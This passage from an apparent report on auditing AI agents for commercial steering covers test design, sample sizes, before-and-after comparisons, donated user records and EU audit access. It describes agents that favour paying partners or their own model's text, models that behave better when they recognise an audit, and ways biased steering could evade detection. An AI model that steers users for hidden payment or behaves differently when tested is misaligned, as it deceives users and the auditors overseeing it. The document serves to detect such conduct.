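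The evaluation contains little evidence about conflicts of interest, because the conflict rule applied to only three scenarios. The agent passed all three, but a model that failed half the time would still pass all three once in eight attempts. An earlier version of the software recorded a pass whenever it detected no payment, even if the scenario didn't involve one, which hid this gap. Greenwood changed those passes to "not applicable".

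Greenwood warns against reading the pass rates as "broad empirical validation" and says they don't certify any agent as loyal. The test used a model with written instructions, not a finished product, and nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between repeated runs.

Steering is also hard to detect from one reply. In one scenario, the agent recommends a television while earning a 3% commission on Samsung sales. If it chooses a Samsung, the commission may have swayed it, or the Samsung may be the best television. An auditor has to run the same request without the commission to find out which.

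### A worked audit of an introducing agent

An audit of introductions could use the same comparison. The auditor writes profiles of people who have just moved to a city and want to go climbing, each with an age, a level of ability and some free evenings. The agent chooses from five groups, including a commercial gym, that suit these people about equally well. In one version of the test the gym pays the operator $45 for each new member, and in the other it pays nothing.

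The two arms differ only in whether the gym pays, and both use the same profiles, group descriptions and model version. The auditor shuffles the order of the groups and alternates between the arms, so that a software update or a busy hour affects both. The main measurement is how often the agent puts the gym first. If it does so more often when the gym pays, by more than chance would explain, the payment has caused steering.

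If five groups are equally suitable, the gym might come first 20% of the time without payment. The auditor has to measure this rate, because models recommend some options more often than others even when nobody has paid. According to *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended their top-ranked brand in 70% to 76% of replies.

The number of trials depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. For each arm,

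n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of trials in which the gym comes first without payment and p₂ is the share with payment. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when payment has no effect. The value 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. For a rise from 20% to 25%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

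The audit therefore needs about 1,090 trials in each arm, or 2,180 in total. If the gym came first 218 times without payment and 273 times with it, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5.

| Gym first without payment | Gym first with payment | Trials needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
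| 20% | 21% | 25,550 |

Small effects are expensive to detect but can still matter. If 10 million people each asked for a climbing group, an increase of one percentage point in the share sent to the gym would send another 100,000 people there.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Using 1,090 different profiles once in each arm is therefore better than using ten profiles 109 times, which would reveal little about anyone else. Having the same profiles in both arms also makes the comparison more precise, so 1,090 is probably a little more than necessary. The auditor should choose the gym in advance, because testing 20 honest partners at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average.

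### When outsiders cannot switch the payment

In experiments on sponsored recommendations, the researchers themselves wrote the sponsor into the model's instructions. An outsider can't do that to a commercial agent. The operator may keep payment data in ranking code that only its staff can change.

But partnerships begin and end, so an auditor can compare recommendations before and after. Suppose an agent put a gym first in 30% of replies before the gym started paying and 38% afterwards. Over the same period, the rate for similar gyms that never paid rose from 30% to 33%. The estimated effect of payment is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. The gym might have opened a better climbing wall just as it started paying, which could also explain the rise, so auditors would want to see the same pattern at several gyms. A cooperating gym could help by switching its payments on and off in randomly chosen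 weeks.

A change in the law can serve the same purpose. Amazon's brands had an advantage of about 30 positions before the European Union designated the company a gatekeeper in September 2023, which subjected it to rules against self-preferencing. The advantage shrank soon afterwards. Shoppers' tastes probably didn't change that quickly, so the timing suggests Amazon had chosen at least part of the advantage. Amazon may also have moved some products lower than shoppers would have liked in order to satisfy the regulator.

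When a model's preference comes from training, auditors have no payment to switch off, but they can sometimes change the model's apparent identity, as Lehr and colleagues did when they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini. They can also compare the agent's choices with those of other models. Suppose an agent prefers self-descriptions written by its own model to those written by a rival model 70% of the time. If other models also choose those descriptions 70% of the time, the text may just be better. If they choose them only 50% of the time, the agent favors its own model's writing by 20 percentage points.

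In the hiring experiment by Xu and colleagues, models also preferred résumés they had written to those written by other models. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of data from a different experiment, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. An auditor who compared only human and AI writing could wrongly conclude that a model favors one company when it prefers AI writing in general.

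### Personalised answers and donated data

A screenshot of one suspicious recommendation is weak evidence of steering, because even without steering, two users may get different suggestions, and so may one user who asks twice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) sent 117 shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. Of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same question, on average only about 18% appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the study counted different names for the same phone as different products.

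The researchers also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. For identical questions sent moments apart, the websites cited by the public and developer versions overlapped by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Auditors often prefer developer versions because they are easier to control, but passing a test there is weak evidence about the product people use.

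Fixed profiles in the public product solve only part of the problem because they can't reproduce years of email and friendships. Auditors also need records from real users. The Amazon studies show how people can donate these records through a browser extension. But a personal agent may run on its operator's servers and communicate through a phone app, where an extension can't record its suggestions. The operator would then have to provide a way for users to export them.

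Donated records also contain information about friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. An export could replace names with codes and include only the request, the candidates, their order and any payment. The volunteers would still differ from other users. To join the 2025 Amazon experiment, for example, people had to shop mainly on a computer, and only 52% of those who answered the recruitment survey did.

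### Finding candidates the agent left out

Housing researchers could detect missing homes by comparing the lists given to two testers. Comparing results works less well when the agent omits the same club for everyone. An auditor can solve this by adding invented groups to a test copy of the system. If a suitable group appears in the results only when its record shows a partnership, the auditor has found steering at the stage where the agent gathers candidates.

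For real groups, the auditor needs a log of rejected candidates that also records any benefit to the operator. Some systems already keep part of this. In tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's developer version returned an average of 37 web pages per search but cited only about three in its answer. The record shows that the other pages were available, but not why they were left out.

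A log of rejected candidates leaves out those the agent never found. Auditors could compare the agent's candidate pool with an independent directory of local clubs and calculate what share of paying and non-paying groups the agent found. If it found 95% of the gyms that pay and 40% of the volunteer clubs, the operator would need to explain the gap, which could come from steering or from the clubs' old websites.

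### Testing without deceiving or harming people

Housing testers take up a real estate agent's time, but a false introduction can do more harm. Someone might spend a week looking forward to meeting a person who doesn't exist. Invented candidates should stay in a test system where no real user can see them. Researchers who want to study real meetings need consent from everyone involved, including the person the user is introduced to.

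One person's introduction can also affect other people's experiences. Suppose a researcher randomly gives half the participants in a city a ranking that favours the paying gym. That group crowds the gym's beginners' sessions, while the rest find more space and attention at the volunteer club. The comparison exaggerates the harm from steering because the experiment has made the club better for the other half. Measuring only the agent's first suggestion avoids this problem. To measure effects on friendships, researchers could assign whole cities to one ranking or the other.

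Assigning cities requires more people, because users in the same city tend to have similar experiences. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users in each city and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 109 users per city and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 2.08. The 1,090 users in each arm become about 2,270, spread over 21 cities instead of ten.

Friendships also take months to form, and steering changes the suggestion for only some users. Suppose 30% of newcomers would make a friend under a neutral ranking, but a payment changes the suggestion for one user in 20 and lowers those users' chances to 10%. The overall rate would fall from 30% to 29%, and an audit would need about 32,600 people in each arm to detect the difference.

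A much smaller trial is possible if the operator can calculate both rankings for every user. Researchers would recruit only people for whom the rankings disagree and randomly assign each person to one of the two. The comparison would then be between 30% and 10%, which needs about 60 people in each group. The auditor can report the difference in rankings immediately, then follow the participants for a year to find out whether that difference mattered.

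### Agents that behave differently during a test

A model may recognise an audit and behave better than usual. An operator could also write software that treats suspected test accounts differently. A test account with an empty inbox and a thousand requests for a climbing group would be easy to identify.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made their tests look fairly ordinary. They used real people's questions with the original spelling, opened a new browser profile for each request to ChatGPT and Gemini, and connected through household internet addresses in the Netherlands. Auditors of personal agents could ask volunteers to make some of the test requests from accounts they already use, then compare the results with donated records of everyday requests. If the paying gym came first in 20% of tests but 25% of similar everyday requests, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the agent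 was treating tests differently.

A stronger check is for the auditor to replay requests that the agent answered last month, ranking the same candidates again with the operator's benefit set to zero. The agent can't have behaved better for the audit, because it had already answered. The replay requires access to the operator's logs and code, and some assurance that the operator hasn't altered them. Setting the benefit to zero also doesn't remove a preference built into the model.

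### Access for auditors under EU law

European law may give auditors some of this access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It was the first generative AI service to come under the act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

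The act requires these services to undergo independent audits every year at their own expense. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say include risks to consumers who shop online. The Commission can order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. Only this last power comes close to letting someone rerun the ranking of candidates with the operator's benefit removed.

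It is unclear how well these rules fit introductions. A researcher would have to argue that steering people towards certain clubs or employers is a systemic risk rather than a series of bad suggestions. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) expects many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. A matchmaker that arranges a few thousand dates a month is far below the threshold, so outsiders would still depend on donated data and natural changes in fees.

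### Steering that audits would still miss

An operator that gains when its users stay at home is especially hard to audit. No gym or other third party pays it for referrals, so an auditor can't vary a payment and see whether the agent's suggestions change. An auditor could instead compare how often the agent suggests meeting people under two pricing plans, one of which earns the operator more from long conversations. Lonely people might choose that plan more often, so a fair test would need the operator to assign plans at random. The operator might also use the same model for both plans, in which case the comparison could miss any steering.

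An operator can also avoid detection by keeping its bias small or confining it to a few users. A 5-point effect limited to one user in ten averages half a point across all users, which an audit with 1,090 trials in each arm would almost certainly miss. Auditors can test groups they suspect the operator is targeting, such as wealthy users or newcomers, but only if they think of those groups in advance.

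Some omissions leave auditors with nothing to compare. The colleague two desks away who grew up in Bogotá appears in no public directory and has no contract with the operator. If the agent never considers him, its log won't contain his name either.
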